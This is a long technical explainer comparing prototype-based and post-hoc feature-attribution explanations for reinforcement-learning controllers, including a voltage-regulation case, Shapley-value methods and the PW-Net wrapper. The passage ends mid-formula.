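# Exemplar-based (pre-hoc) explanations and post-hoc feature attribution for multi-step controllers: how they differ and how to compare them

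## What is being compared

A controller, or policy, is a system that repeatedly maps what it observes to an action, where each action affects what it observes next. For example, a driving policy turns camera frames into steering and braking, and a voltage regulator turns grid readings into commands for batteries and solar panels. Engineers often build such controllers by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The result is usually a neural network that nobody can understand by reading its parameters, but the people who must approve or supervise it want to know why it acts as it does.

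Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to a controller's action. Exemplar-based explanation points to a recorded case that resembles the present situation. Researchers tend to call attribution "post-hoc" (worked out afterwards for a finished controller) and exemplars "pre-hoc" (built into the controller). This conflates the form an explanation takes with whether it is built into the controller, and researchers disagree about which systems count as pre-hoc.

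### A controller at work

*Scenario-Guided Temporal Prototypes in Reinforcement Learning* (Dobravec and Žabkar, 2026) describes a case small enough to follow step by step. The controller manages a simulation of a real low-voltage network run by the Slovenian distribution company Elektro Gorenjska. Seven customers on the network have solar panels and batteries that the controller can control. At midday the panels feed power into the network and raise the voltage, most of all at the far end of the line. The controller has to keep every voltage between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value.

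The controller acts every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. At each step it receives the state, which here is the voltage at every bus (a connection point on the network), and outputs an action made up of seven numbers between −1 and 1, one for each customer. A negative number lowers that customer's consumption or raises their exports, and a positive number cuts their generation. A power-flow simulation then calculates the resulting voltages. The controller also receives a reward, a single number that balances voltage quality against the amount of intervention and the energy lost in the network. Training aims to maximize the reward accumulated over many steps, so a command that gives a low reward at noon can still be right if it leads to higher rewards by evening.

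A trajectory is a recorded sequence of observations and actions, and a window is a fixed-length stretch of a trajectory. The word "state" is slightly too strong for the voltage readings. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reserves "observation" for cases where a controller gets only partial information about its state. The readings seem partial because they leave out how full the batteries are.

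Most explanation methods were developed for a simpler task, classifying single images, where the label has no effect on which image comes next. The voltage controller's commands affect its later inputs. If it fills the batteries at eleven o'clock, they have less room at one, and the voltages it reads at one already reflect what it did at eleven. So the reason for a command may lie hours back. The controller also outputs seven numbers rather than one label, and an operator may learn nothing about the command to customer 7 from an explanation of the command to customer 3.

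Visual similarity is mostly enough when explaining an image classifier by pointing to similar cases, but explaining a controller this way requires a measure of similarity that also tracks which action each situation calls for. *ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an agent playing Super Mario. A green pipe and a hole in the ground look nothing alike, yet both call for a jump, while two nearly identical frames can call for different moves.

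### Two explanations of one action

Suppose that at one in the afternoon the controller sends customer 7, at the far end of the line, the command 0.60: cut generation. With invented numbers, a feature attribution for that command might read:

> For an average reading, the command would have been 0.05. The voltage of 1.047 at the last bus added 0.45, and the voltage of 1.031 halfway along the line added 0.10.

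The average reading is the baseline, the reference input that represents an absent feature. When the inputs are pixels, people usually show the scores as a heat map over the image, called a saliency map. SHAP, the best-known family of methods for numerical inputs, estimates how much revealing each input changes the output, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the inputs.

An exemplar-based explanation of the same command might read:

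> Today so far resembles this recorded day, when solar output peaked at midday and the controller cut generation at the end of the line. The controller is doing the same now.

Dobravec and Žabkar give sample explanations in nearly this form. An exemplar is a real recorded case used to explain a decision. If the controller computes how similar the present situation is to that case when it chooses its action, the case (or its encoded form) is also a prototype. In the voltage study, each prototype is a window covering a whole day, so it is a temporal prototype.

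An operator who suspects a faulty sensor at the last bus would find the attribution more useful. The exemplar would be more useful for checking whether the controller has mistaken a cloudy day for a sunny one, provided the exemplar reflects how the controller decided.

### Timing and form

A pre-hoc explanation reports quantities that the controller itself used to choose the action. Other writers call this ante-hoc, intrinsic or interpretable by design. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that plays no part in choosing the action. Either kind can use features or cases, and all four combinations exist.

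One example of the familiar post-hoc, feature-based explanation is close to the voltage problem. Dobravec and Žabkar report that Zhang, Xu and Zhang applied SHAP in 2020 to a reinforcement-learning controller for power-system emergencies. The usual example of a pre-hoc, case-based explanation is the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net), which Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023) introduced in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*. PW-Net is a layer on top of an already trained controller, and it turns similarities to chosen prototypes into actions.

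The other two pairings get less attention. ProtoX explains in cases but is post-hoc: it learns to imitate an agent and then accounts for the agent's moves by comparison with prototypical situations. On the pre-hoc side, Saulières lists a handful of controllers whose whole policy is an equation, among them one by Landajuela and colleagues from 2021. In the simplest such equation the command is a sum of terms, each a weight times a reading. Every term is then a feature's contribution, and the controller had to calculate it in order to act. (With a more tangled equation the split into contributions is no longer so obvious.)

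| | Explained in features | Explained in cases |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-hoc | Landajuela and colleagues' policy in the form of an equation | PW-Net, by Kenny, Tucker and Shah |
| Post-hoc | Zhang, Xu and Zhang's SHAP scores for an emergency controller | ProtoX, by Ragodos and colleagues |

Comparing PW-Net with SHAP changes both properties in this table at once. If operators then do better with PW-Net, the cause could be the cases or the fact that the controller used them. An experimenter needs the less common cells as controls to tell these apart. Dobravec and Žabkar also conflate the two properties when they object that post-hoc methods such as saliency maps offer no consistent rationale in terms of representative cases. This is a fair criticism of explaining in features but not of post-hoc explanation in general, since ProtoX is post-hoc and supplies cases.

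### The quarrel over "pre-hoc"

A buyer who hears "pre-hoc" will probably assume that the explanations are faithful, meaning that they correctly describe what the controller computes. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarizes the standard view that post-hoc methods operate independently of the model, which makes them portable but keeps them from accurately capturing how it decides, whereas inherently transparent models come with a guarantee of reliability.

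Researchers disagree about whether PW-Net is pre-hoc. Kenny, Tucker and Shah present it as interpretable by design because prototypes mediate its decisions. Dobravec and Žabkar, who build on it, call it pre-hoc. Vamshi and Yang (2026), who also build on it in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, call its interpretability post-hoc. They reserve "pre-hoc" for ProtoPNet, an earlier image classifier that learns its prototypes during its own training. However, Vamshi and Yang also describe their work as resting on networks that are interpretable by design, and Dobravec and Žabkar say in their experiments that the explanations arise after training.

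Much of the trouble is that papers measure "before" and "after" from different events. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues, 2026) measures from training. Pre-hoc design happens before and during training, and post-hoc methods apply only afterwards. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a review of explanation methods for language models, the event is the prediction. An intrinsic explanation arises while the model predicts, and the model relies on it. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) discusses work on a third kind of timing, in which a system explains an event to its user before, during or after the event.

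PW-Net is post-hoc by the first criterion, because it starts from a controller that has finished training, but intrinsic by the second, because it computes its similarities when it makes a decision and depends on them. Saulières has another criterion, which distinguishes between a single policy that is readable from the start and a second policy that learns to imitate an opaque first one. By that criterion, PW-Net looks like an imitator.

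Acun and Nasraoui, in *In-Training Explainability Frameworks*, use "pre-hoc" in yet another sense, which doesn't involve prototypes. They train a transparent model, a sparse logistic regression, and then an opaque model that is penalized for disagreeing with it. The transparent model is used to explain the opaque model's predictions. On a set of 100,000 film ratings, the penalty raised agreement between the two models from 0.83 to 0.91 (where 1 is perfect), with no loss of accuracy. Even at 0.91, the transparent model would have answered differently for some of the predictions it is used to explain.

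Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that the boundary between ante-hoc and post-hoc methods is vague. A decision tree, which reaches its output through a chain of simple questions about the input, is the standard example of a transparent model, but a large enough tree is too complex for anyone to follow. An algorithm can make it readable again by extracting a few compact rules, or by comparing two adjacent leaves to find a change to the input that would have altered the output. Under most definitions, these results would be post-hoc because the algorithm runs on a finished model, even though they are true of the tree. Conversely, a linear model with only a few terms is transparent on paper, but that doesn't help anyone understand it if its inputs are unreadable numbers from a neural network.

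PW-Net is uncomfortably similar to the linear model. It also adds up a modest number of terms, and it calculates them from a latent representation, the vector of numbers that a neural network's encoder produces from an observation. Its advantage is that each term belongs to a recorded case that a person can look at, though the person may not see in the case what the network measured.

### Is the thing explained the thing that is deployed?

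Sokol and Vogt suggest asking where an explanation gets its information. The explanation is endogenous if it comes from the model itself and uses the model's own features, and exogenous if it comes from a separate model or a different representation of the data. For controllers, a buyer can ask the vendor whether the system being explained is the one that is deployed. The answer can be no under Leue and colleagues' definition of an explainable system, which allows one system to explain another. In their running example, a smart-home app explains a coffee machine.

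PW-Net is a wrapper, a prototype-based layer trained on top of an original controller's encoder to imitate its actions. If the grid company hands control to the wrapper, the similarities to prototypes produce the commands, so an operator who reads those similarities is reading part of the calculation. The explanation is then pre-hoc, regardless of which was trained first. If the company instead leaves the original controller in charge and shows the wrapper's cases on a screen beside it, the wrapper is a post-hoc stand-in. It may imitate the controller closely (high fidelity), but wherever the two differ, its cases explain a command that nobody issued. Dobravec and Žabkar's wrapper, a temporal extension of PW-Net, did differ from the original controller in the voltage simulation, earning 95% of its average reward over 20 episodes.

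A method's row depends on whether it is the agent playing, not on its architecture. ProtoX, much like PW-Net, chooses an action from a weighted sum of similarities to prototypes and learns by imitation. But Ragodos and colleagues built it to match another agent, and they state that its own performance at the task is not the goal. It belongs in the post-hoc row because the other agent is playing. If ProtoX played instead, it would belong in the row above.

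Passing the test doesn't make an explanation pre-hoc, so the earlier definition is still needed. SHAP scores for a deployed controller pass because they concern the deployed system, but they are post-hoc because the controller never used them to choose anything. The rules a large decision tree followed to reach its output are pre-hoc, even if an algorithm has to extract them later. Acun and Nasraoui's explanations fail the test because they come from the logistic regression, while the opaque model makes the predictions. A post-hoc explanation, such as a counterfactual taken from a tree's leaves, can still be completely correct about the model it explains.

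In the voltage study, Dobravec and Žabkar call the original controller the policy "to be explained", which would make their wrapper a stand-in, but elsewhere they describe the wrapper as the policy that acts. They report no field deployment, so both readings remain possible. They expect any real installation to keep its usual safeguards, including limits on actions, rule-based overrides, and human approval in unfamiliar situations. When one of these safeguards changes a command, the cited cases explain what the wrapper proposed, but the operator also needs to know about the safeguard to understand why the network received a different command.

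## Computing feature attributions for a multi-step controller

To compute a feature attribution for a controller, an engineer must choose which output to explain, which inputs to score, what it means for an input to be absent, and how to estimate the scores. Software packages have defaults for most of these choices, so people often make them without noticing. Two engineers who choose differently can get different scores for the same command from the same controller without either making a mistake.

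### Output, inputs and absence

The output being explained has to be a single number. The voltage controller sends seven commands at every step, so the engineer must first choose one customer's command, or some total of the seven, to explain. A controller that chooses from a list, such as left, straight on or right, doesn't output a number like this, so the usual solution is to explain the probability of the action it took. The action's position in the list can't be used instead, because if left is 1 and right is 3, their average is 2, which means straight on. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, rule out this kind of averaging for discrete actions.

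An attribution can only score the inputs that the controller reads. The original controller in the voltage study reads only the present voltages, so even if it has to cut generation at one o'clock because the batteries are already full, an attribution can only divide the credit among the one o'clock voltages. If a controller reads a window of past readings, an attribution can score every signal at every past step in that window.

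Absence is the hardest choice. A neural network needs a number in every input slot, so nobody can simply delete a reading. Early work on classifiers retrained the model for every subset of inputs, which becomes infeasible with more than a few. Another option is a special value that means "missing", but, as Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, point out, a network that never met this value in training has no reason to treat it that way. Most methods therefore fill the gap with recorded values and average the results. Write f for the output, x for the present reading, C for the set of inputs that stay known, and v(C) for the output when only those are known. There are two common averages:

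> Marginal: v(C) = average of f(x on C, X elsewhere), with X drawn from all recorded states
>
> Conditional: v(C) = average of f(X), with X drawn only from recorded states that agree with x on C

Suppose the voltage at the last bus is 1.047 and the engineer hides the voltage halfway along the line. The marginal average replaces the hidden voltage with values from any hour, including the middle of the night. The conditional average uses only values from moments when the last bus was also at 1.047, which were probably sunny middays when the voltage halfway along the line was high too.

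### Saliency maps

The cheapest saliency map uses the gradient:

> Sᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

The score is the rate at which the output changes as input i changes slightly. One backward pass through the network produces the scores for all inputs, and the engineer doesn't have to define what it means for an input to be absent. However, an input can contribute a lot to the output even when small changes to it have little effect. The voltage controller's commands are capped at 1. If a very high voltage has already pushed a command up against that limit, a slightly higher voltage changes almost nothing, so the reading responsible for the command scores close to zero.

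Perturbation methods alter part of the input and measure how far the output moves. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) did this for game-playing agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. They blur a small patch of the current frame, centred on the pixel (i, j):

> I′ = I × (1 − M) + blur(I) × M

I is the frame, and M is a mask that is 1 at the centre of the patch and fades to 0 around it. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. They then run the agent on both versions and compare:

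> S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I₁, …, Iₜ) − π(I₁, …, I′ₜ)‖²

Here π is the list of numbers that the network assigns to the possible actions before converting them to probabilities, and the double bars denote the length of the difference. Repeating the calculation for patches across the frame gives the map. Replacing π with the network's estimate of future reward gives a second map, which shows which parts of the frame that estimate depends on.

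The blur changes only the latest frame. If the agent has a memory, the map shows what a patch adds to what the network has retained from earlier frames, so a ball that has been in view for some time may score low because the network has already stored its position. Blurring also doesn't change an evenly coloured patch, so the patch scores zero however much its colour matters. And because the method hides one patch at a time, when two patches carry the same information, hiding either one changes little and both score low.

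Some networks supply a map of their own. An attention layer computes a relevance number eᵢ for each part of the input, converts these numbers into weights that sum to 1, and passes on a weighted sum of the parts' encodings zᵢ:

> αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ), layer output = Σᵢ αᵢ zᵢ

Plotting the weights requires no extra computation. The plot is also a pre-hoc explanation, since the controller used the weights to choose its action. But the weights are easy to misread as contributions. A part with a large weight contributes nothing if its encoding is zero or if later layers discard it. The encoding of one part may also already contain information from other parts before the weights are applied.

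### Shapley values

Shapley values handle redundancy by hiding the inputs in every possible combination. They come from cooperative game theory, where the problem is to divide the credit for a joint result. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament in which parties A and B hold 49 seats each and party C holds two. Passing a vote takes a majority, so any two parties can do it but none can do it alone. The Shapley calculation adds the parties to a coalition one at a time, in every possible order, and credits the party that secures the majority. This is always the second party to join. Each party joins second in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit, even though C has only two seats.

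For a controller, the inputs take the place of the parties and the output takes the place of the vote. With n inputs, the score of input i is

> φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every set C of inputs other than i, and |C| is the number of inputs in the set. The right-hand bracket is the change in the controller's output from adding input i to C. The left-hand bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in C come before i.

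The scores have a property called efficiency:

> φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = v(all inputs) − v(no inputs)

Shapley values sum to the output minus the baseline output. In the sample attribution for customer 7, 0.45 and 0.10 add up to the difference between the baseline command of 0.05 and the actual 0.60. Shapley values also give equal scores to inputs that always make an equal difference, give zero to an input that never makes any, and combine linearly when two controllers are mixed. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other way of dividing the credit has all four properties. Beechey and colleagues consider this a decisive advantage over gradient and perturbation methods, some of which can score the inputs differently for two networks with identical outputs. But the proof takes v as given, so it guarantees a fair division of v even if the engineer has defined an absent input badly.

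### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Since a controller's commands affect its later inputs, hiding a reading can change the command, the states that follow, and the reward. The baseline also depends on the controller, because the values that replace hidden readings come from states recorded while it ran. A retrained controller visits different states, so its attribution scores can change even at a moment when its command stays the same.

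In 2023, Beechey and colleagues began to work out what Shapley values mean under these conditions. Their 2025 paper completes the framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), which has three targets of explanation, each with its own v(C).

An attribution of behaviour explains the controller's action. For discrete actions, v(C) is the average probability of the chosen action over the states that match the current state on the features in C, weighted by how often the controller visits them. For a continuous command, v(C) is the average command over the same states.

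The outcome is the expected return, meaning the total reward from now on (usually with later rewards counting for less). The value v(C) is the expected return when the controller acts on C alone whenever it is in the state being explained, and on full information everywhere else. Hiding inputs only in that state keeps the effects of missing information at other times out of the score. The 2023 paper also defines a global version that hides the inputs in every state, to show which sensors matter most overall.

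A prediction is an estimate of the return, made by the controller or by an observer. For a prediction, v(C) is the average estimate over the states that have the same values for the features in C. Hiding an input changes the estimate but not the controller's behavior.

These can differ in very small problems. Beechey and colleagues describe a self-driving car that follows road signs, each with an arrow and a distance. The sign at the first junction points right and reads 10 miles. Turning right takes the car to a second junction, where the sign points left and reads 2 miles. Turning left there takes it to its destination. A left turn at the first junction would have led to an equally short route, but a right turn at the second takes the car off the map and ends the trip. The car loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 for arriving, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the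 second.

Take the right turn at the first junction. The car spends half its decisions at each junction, so with no information the probability of turning right is 0.5. The arrow alone identifies the junction and raises the probability to 1. So does the distance alone, and so do both together. The arrow's score is its effect when revealed first and its effect when revealed second, averaged:

> φ(arrow) = ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25

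The distance also scores 0.25, and the two scores add up to the rise from 0.5 to 1. For the outcome, v(C) is 8 whatever information the car has, because either turn leads to an equally short route, so the arrow scores 0. For the prediction, an observer who knows nothing expects 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. The arrow shows that the car is at the more distant junction and lowers the estimate to 8, which gives the arrow a score of −0.25.

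| Score of the arrow for | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Outcome (expected return) | 0 | +2.5 |
| Prediction (estimated return) | −0.25 | +0.25 |

At the second junction, a car with no information would turn the wrong way half the time and earn 4 points on average instead of 9, so the gain of 5 points is divided between the arrow and the distance. Someone deciding which signs to maintain needs the outcome row, because the behaviour row would rank the two signs equally.

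### The case against earlier uses of SHAP

Beechey and colleagues claimed in 2023 that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning were "incorrect or incomplete". Researchers had applied the SHAP software directly to controllers for traffic signals, drone navigation, automatic docking, a robot that moves a lever, and power-system emergencies. Some applied it to the policy and others to the value function, which estimates the return.

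The criticism of incorrectness applies mainly to attributions computed on the value function. Hiding an input changes the estimated return, but the estimate still assumes that the controller will see every input when it acts. The scores therefore show how each input affects the forecast. In Beechey and colleagues' tic-tac-toe example, the agent will lose unless it blocks the opponent's row at once. Both sides otherwise play perfectly, so every game ends in a draw, the estimated return is zero in every position, and every square gets a score of zero. The outcome attribution instead gives the most weight to the opponent's two marks, which are the reason to block. Beechey and colleagues classify Zhang, Xu and Zhang's SHAP scores for power-system emergencies as value-function attributions, so an operator would be wrong to treat those scores as reasons for a command.

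On this account, attributions for the policy are incomplete because they leave out performance. In one square of a grid puzzle from the 2023 paper, the agent's x coordinate contributes more than its y coordinate to the probability of the best move. Yet both contribute equally to the return, because knowing x alone also makes the worst move more likely. According to the 2023 paper, the SHAP software is also limited because it offers only marginal averages, which treat the inputs as independent when in most control problems they aren't.

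This criticism is weaker for the voltage controller because its commands are continuous, and the 2025 paper treats SHAP applied to a continuous policy as a special case of its own behaviour explanation, with marginal averaging. The paper favours conditional averaging but leaves the choice to the user, provided the user understands the assumption. An engineer who explains the command itself and states the baseline is therefore justified in using SHAP, as long as nobody takes the scores to show which sensors the network needs for good voltage.

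The objection to value functions doesn't fully apply to controllers that estimate the return of each possible action and take the highest. The gap between the best estimate and the runner-up decides the action, so an attribution for that gap explains the choice, while an attribution for one estimate alone doesn't.

### The cost of a day's window

Seven readings at one moment have 2⁷, or 128, subsets, few enough for a computer to evaluate them all. A controller that reads seven signals at each of a day's 96 steps has 672 inputs and 2⁶⁷² subsets, or about 2 × 10²⁰². For each subset, an exact calculation also averages over the recorded states. Attributing outcomes takes even more computation, because each subset defines a slightly different controller whose return has to be estimated.

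Scoring groups of inputs instead of individual inputs reduces the number of subsets. Treating each signal's whole day as one input brings the count back to 128 subsets but loses all information about timing. Splitting each day into four blocks gives 28 groups and about 268 million subsets. Beechey and colleagues suggest using groupShapley, a grouping method from work on classifiers.

Another approach is to draw random orders of the inputs, reveal the inputs one at a time in each order, and average the change in v that each input produces. A single pass through 672 inputs takes 673 evaluations of v. A stable average requires many passes, and the whole calculation must be repeated for each command.

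Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train networks to produce the scores instead. Their method, FastSVERL, explains behaviour in two stages. The first network receives a state with a random selection of inputs hidden, and is trained to predict the probability that the controller assigned to an action when all inputs were visible. It can't match that probability exactly, because many different states look the same once some inputs are hidden. Under a squared-error penalty, its best prediction is the average probability over those states, which is the conditional v(C).

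The second network takes the full state and outputs one score φ̂ᵢ for every input. Its training minimizes

> average over states, actions and subsets C of [ v(C) − v(no inputs) − Σ φ̂ᵢ over i in C ]²

The scores of any subset of inputs should add up to what that subset contributes. If the subsets are sampled in suitable proportions and the scores are constrained to satisfy the efficiency property, the scores that minimize the training loss are the Shapley values. The network's output doesn't satisfy efficiency on its own, so a final step divides any shortfall equally among the inputs. After training, the network can compute the scores for a new state in a single pass.

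Because of the equal division, the corrected scores always sum to the right total, however wrong the individual scores are, so an engineer can't use the sum to check them.

Explaining outcomes requires an additional network that estimates the return for every combination of state and hidden inputs. It is trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, either on new runs of the modified controller or on stored experience. The paper includes a proof that the behaviour and prediction networks reach the exact values under ideal training, but no such proof for the return network.

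They checked accuracy on a tiny version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight inputs and 53 states, for which exact values are available. The mean squared error was below 0.01 for each network they tested in the sequence used to produce an outcome explanation, and errors in the earlier networks made the later ones less accurate. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which would be large compared with a score like the arrow's 0.25, although the actual errors may be much smaller.

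The scaling results are more encouraging. In a family of grid puzzles, the number of training updates grew with the number of states but hardly at all with the number of inputs. In Mastermind games with 24 to 36 inputs and up to at least 280 billion states, the first behaviour network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million updates and the second 0.71 to 0.78 million. Computing time was not recorded, and accuracy could not be measured at this size because the true values are infeasible to compute. The second network's low final loss shows only that it agrees with the first. In an example from the largest game, the attributions look sensible, since the three most recent guesses get most of the credit, while a redundant first guess and the empty rows get almost none.

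Beechey and Şimşek also test a version without the first network. For each training example, they pick one recorded state that matches the visible inputs and use the controller's action probability in that state, although it is noisy. In the small game, this halved the training time and removed the errors that the first network passes on.

A day of voltages is still well beyond what these tests cover. It has 672 inputs, more than eighteen times as many as the largest test, and the readings are continuous, which the paper names as the main unsolved difficulty. Stored experience covers a continuous space only thinly. The shortcut of picking a matching state would rarely find one, because hardly any two recorded moments agree exactly on several voltages. The paper proposes learning a model of which states occur together, but doesn't build one for this purpose.

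### How the scores go wrong

Masking can create input histories that never happen. A marginal average may insert a midnight voltage into a sunny noon, so that the reading drops sharply for fifteen minutes and then recovers. In a feedback system, it can also keep a recorded command while replacing the voltages that the command produced. The network never trained on such inputs, so its output on them can be almost anything. Two signs of this problem are commands that the controller never issues on real inputs and masked windows that lie far from every recorded day. Conditional averaging avoids the problem in principle, but it needs enough similar days to average over. Swapping in longer stretches from real days is cruder but keeps each stretch intact.

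Scores also depend on the baseline. If the engineer in the customer 7 example used an average midday reading as the baseline instead of an average over all hours, the baseline command might be 0.40 rather than 0.05, and 0.20 would be divided between the same two voltages instead of 0.55. Both answers are correct, but the midday baseline explains the difference from a typical noon, while the all-hours baseline explains the difference from a typical moment. Readers can't tell which difference an attribution explains if its baseline isn't reported. A ranking that reverses between two reasonable baselines isn't much use to an operator.

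How credit is divided between correlated sensors depends on how an absent input is defined. If two meters on the same bus always agree and a controller uses only meter A, marginal averaging gives A all the credit, while conditional averaging gives each meter half because B's reading reveals A's. Beechey and colleagues discuss the general case and defend the conditional result as a measure of the information each input carries. That may be what a planner wants when deciding which meters to buy, but it would mislead a technician looking for the faulty meter behind a bad command, who could replace B by mistake. Computing the scores both ways exposes the problem, and scoring the two meters as a group removes it. Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2022) compared marginal and causal Shapley values on the lever-moving robot. Causal Shapley values require someone to supply assumptions about which inputs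 influence which.

Maps computed separately at each step can flicker, with the highlighted inputs changing from one step to the next while the command barely changes. Sometimes the controller really has changed how it interprets its inputs. With sampled Shapley values, the cause may instead be too few samples, which the engineer can check by repeating the calculation for the same step with different random orders. Gradients involve no sampling, but in many networks they jump at certain points even though the output changes smoothly. Averaging over slightly altered copies of the input steadies the map but can also blur a real change. FastSVERL's trained networks give the same answer every time, which removes sampling noise but leaves a fixed error that repetition won't reveal. The networks can also fall behind a controller that is still learning. In the Mastermind tests, their errors spiked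 when the agent improved suddenly, unless they received at least ten updates for each of the agent's.

Averaging the signed scores over a long run does not fix flicker. Beechey and colleagues prove that, with conditional averaging, every input's behaviour score averages exactly zero over the run, because the scores measure departures from the controller's own average. The same holds for prediction scores. Averaging the scores' absolute values avoids this but discards their direction. Outcome scores don't generally cancel, but Beechey and colleagues are unsure what the average of these scores means.

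Some errors arise after the computation, when people interpret the attributions. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues reported that a simulated taxi's y coordinate contributed more to its performance than its x coordinate. They reasoned that knowing y kept the taxi from trying to pick up passengers in the wrong place. Two years later, they said they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates. Their explanation had seemed convincing, but it relied on only a few of the terms in the Shapley sum.

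## Building a controller that decides by comparison with exemplars

An engineer can compute feature attributions for any finished controller, but a controller decides by comparing the current situation with recorded cases only if it is built to do so. The engineer has to choose who picks the cases, whether a case is a single moment or a longer stretch of time, and whether to convert a working controller or train a new one. Most designs start from PW-Net, the wrapper by Kenny, Tucker and Shah, and change one or two of its parts.

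### How PW-Net computes an action

PW-Net needs an original controller whose last layer is linear. In Vamshi and Yang's account, such a controller computes

> π(s) = W f(s) + b

The encoder f turns the state s into a latent representation z, often about a hundred numbers long. The last layer multiplies z by the weights W and adds the constants b. The engineer freezes the encoder so that later training can't change it, then replaces the last layer with a comparison.

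For each output i, such as steering, the engineer picks a few recorded states to serve as prototypes. Every prototype j gets its own projection hᵢⱼ, a small trainable network that turns z into another vector. The present state and the prototype both pass through it:

> zᵢⱼ = hᵢⱼ(f(present state))
>
> pᵢⱼ = hᵢⱼ(f(prototype state))

The projection determines which differences count. A driving policy's encoder may mix the bend ahead, the car's speed and the position of the kerb in the same hundred numbers, and the projection for a left-turn prototype can learn to keep the bend and drop the speed. *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions* (Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, 2023) describes the projection as a single linear layer, but the code's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*, describes networks with several layers.

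The wrapper then turns the distance between the two vectors into a similarity:

> d = ‖zᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ‖
>
> similarity = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

The constant ε is a small positive number that keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. With ε at 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 at distance 0, 1.6 at distance 0.5, 0.7 at distance 1 and 0.2 at distance 2. The similarity never reaches zero, so even a distant prototype shifts the action slightly.

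Each output is a weighted sum of the similarities:

> aᵢ = Σⱼ W′ᵢⱼ × similarityᵢⱼ

The engineer sets the weights W′ by hand. For steering, where −1 is full left and 1 is full right, a right-turn prototype might get a weight of 1 and a left-turn prototype a weight of −1. A fixed function then brings the weighted sum into the permitted range. Steering uses tanh, and the pedals use a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the controller chooses from a list of actions, a softmax converts the sums into probabilities.

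Suppose the car approaches a right-hand bend and lies at distance 0.5 from the right-turn prototype and 2 from the left-turn one. Then

> steering = tanh(1.61 − 0.22) = tanh(1.39) = 0.88

The explanation consists of the terms in this sum. The right-turn case contributed 1.61, and the left-turn case subtracted 0.22. The case with the largest product of weight and similarity should be shown first. It may not be the nearest case, because a nearer one can have a smaller weight.

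If the present state lies far from every prototype, the formula shrinks all the similarities towards zero, and the steering and pedal commands shrink with them. In the voltage problem from the first section, all seven commands would drift to zero, so the controller would not act on any customer. This default may or may not be safe, but an engineer can know it in advance. However, an unfamiliar state may not lie far from every prototype, because the encoder and the projections learned from ordinary operation and can place a strange input close to a familiar one.

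To train the wrapper, the engineer runs the original controller, records its states and actions, and adjusts the projections to minimize

> average over recorded states of ‖a(s) − π(s)‖²

The encoder, prototypes and weights W′ stay fixed. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (2023) describes the same procedure for an energy storage controller, with weights and states chosen by hand.

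The projected prototypes no longer change once training ends, so the engineer can store them. The running controller then only has to encode and project the current state.

Imitation trains the wrapper only on states that the original controller visited, which is a bigger problem for a controller than for an image classifier. Once the wrapper drives, a small steering error can take the car somewhere the original never went. The wrapper has had no practice there, so its next error may be larger. A low error on recorded states therefore doesn't show that the wrapper can drive, and testing that requires letting it drive and adding up the reward.

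### Who picks the prototypes

In the driving task, people can choose prototypes by picking frames that clearly show turning left, turning right, accelerating and braking. Choosing them is much harder when a state is a long list of numbers. Vamshi and Yang give the example of HumanoidStandup, a simulated body that must stand up using 17 continuous joint commands. One shortcut is to define a textbook action, with one command at 1 or −1 and the rest at 0, and use the recorded moment with the closest action as the prototype.

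Clustering avoids the need to choose prototypes by hand. The engineer groups the encoded states that led to each action and uses the centre of each group as a prototype. But a centre is an average and may not match any state that occurred. Joint learning treats the prototypes as adjustable vectors and trains them together with the rest of the wrapper. The engineer still has to replace each vector with a recorded case to have an example to show people, and this replacement changes what the wrapper computes.

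Vamshi and Yang's automatic selection method finds the prototypes before training the wrapper. It first runs the original controller and labels each encoded state with its dominant action, which in the driving task is accelerate, brake, left or right. A one-layer network then learns to map the encoded states into a 50-dimensional space, under two penalties.

The first penalty uses a proxy, which is a trainable point for each label. It is meant to draw states towards the proxy for their own label and away from the others. (The formula as printed does the opposite, because it keeps the signs of an earlier version that used similarity instead of distance. Anyone reimplementing the method should check this.)

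The second penalty preserves the shape of the data. For randomly chosen states, the procedure builds a small flat patch through neighbouring states, three-dimensional by default, and admits a neighbour only if the patch still reconstructs its members well. The similarity of one state to another state's patch is

> s′ = 1 / [(1 + o²)^Nα × (1 + p)^Nβ]

Here o is the distance from the state to the patch and p is the distance along it. The exponent Nα is larger than Nβ, so leaving the patch costs more similarity than moving along it. Averaging the two directions gives s for a pair of states, and the penalty for that pair is

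> [2(1 − s) − distance between the two states in the new space]²

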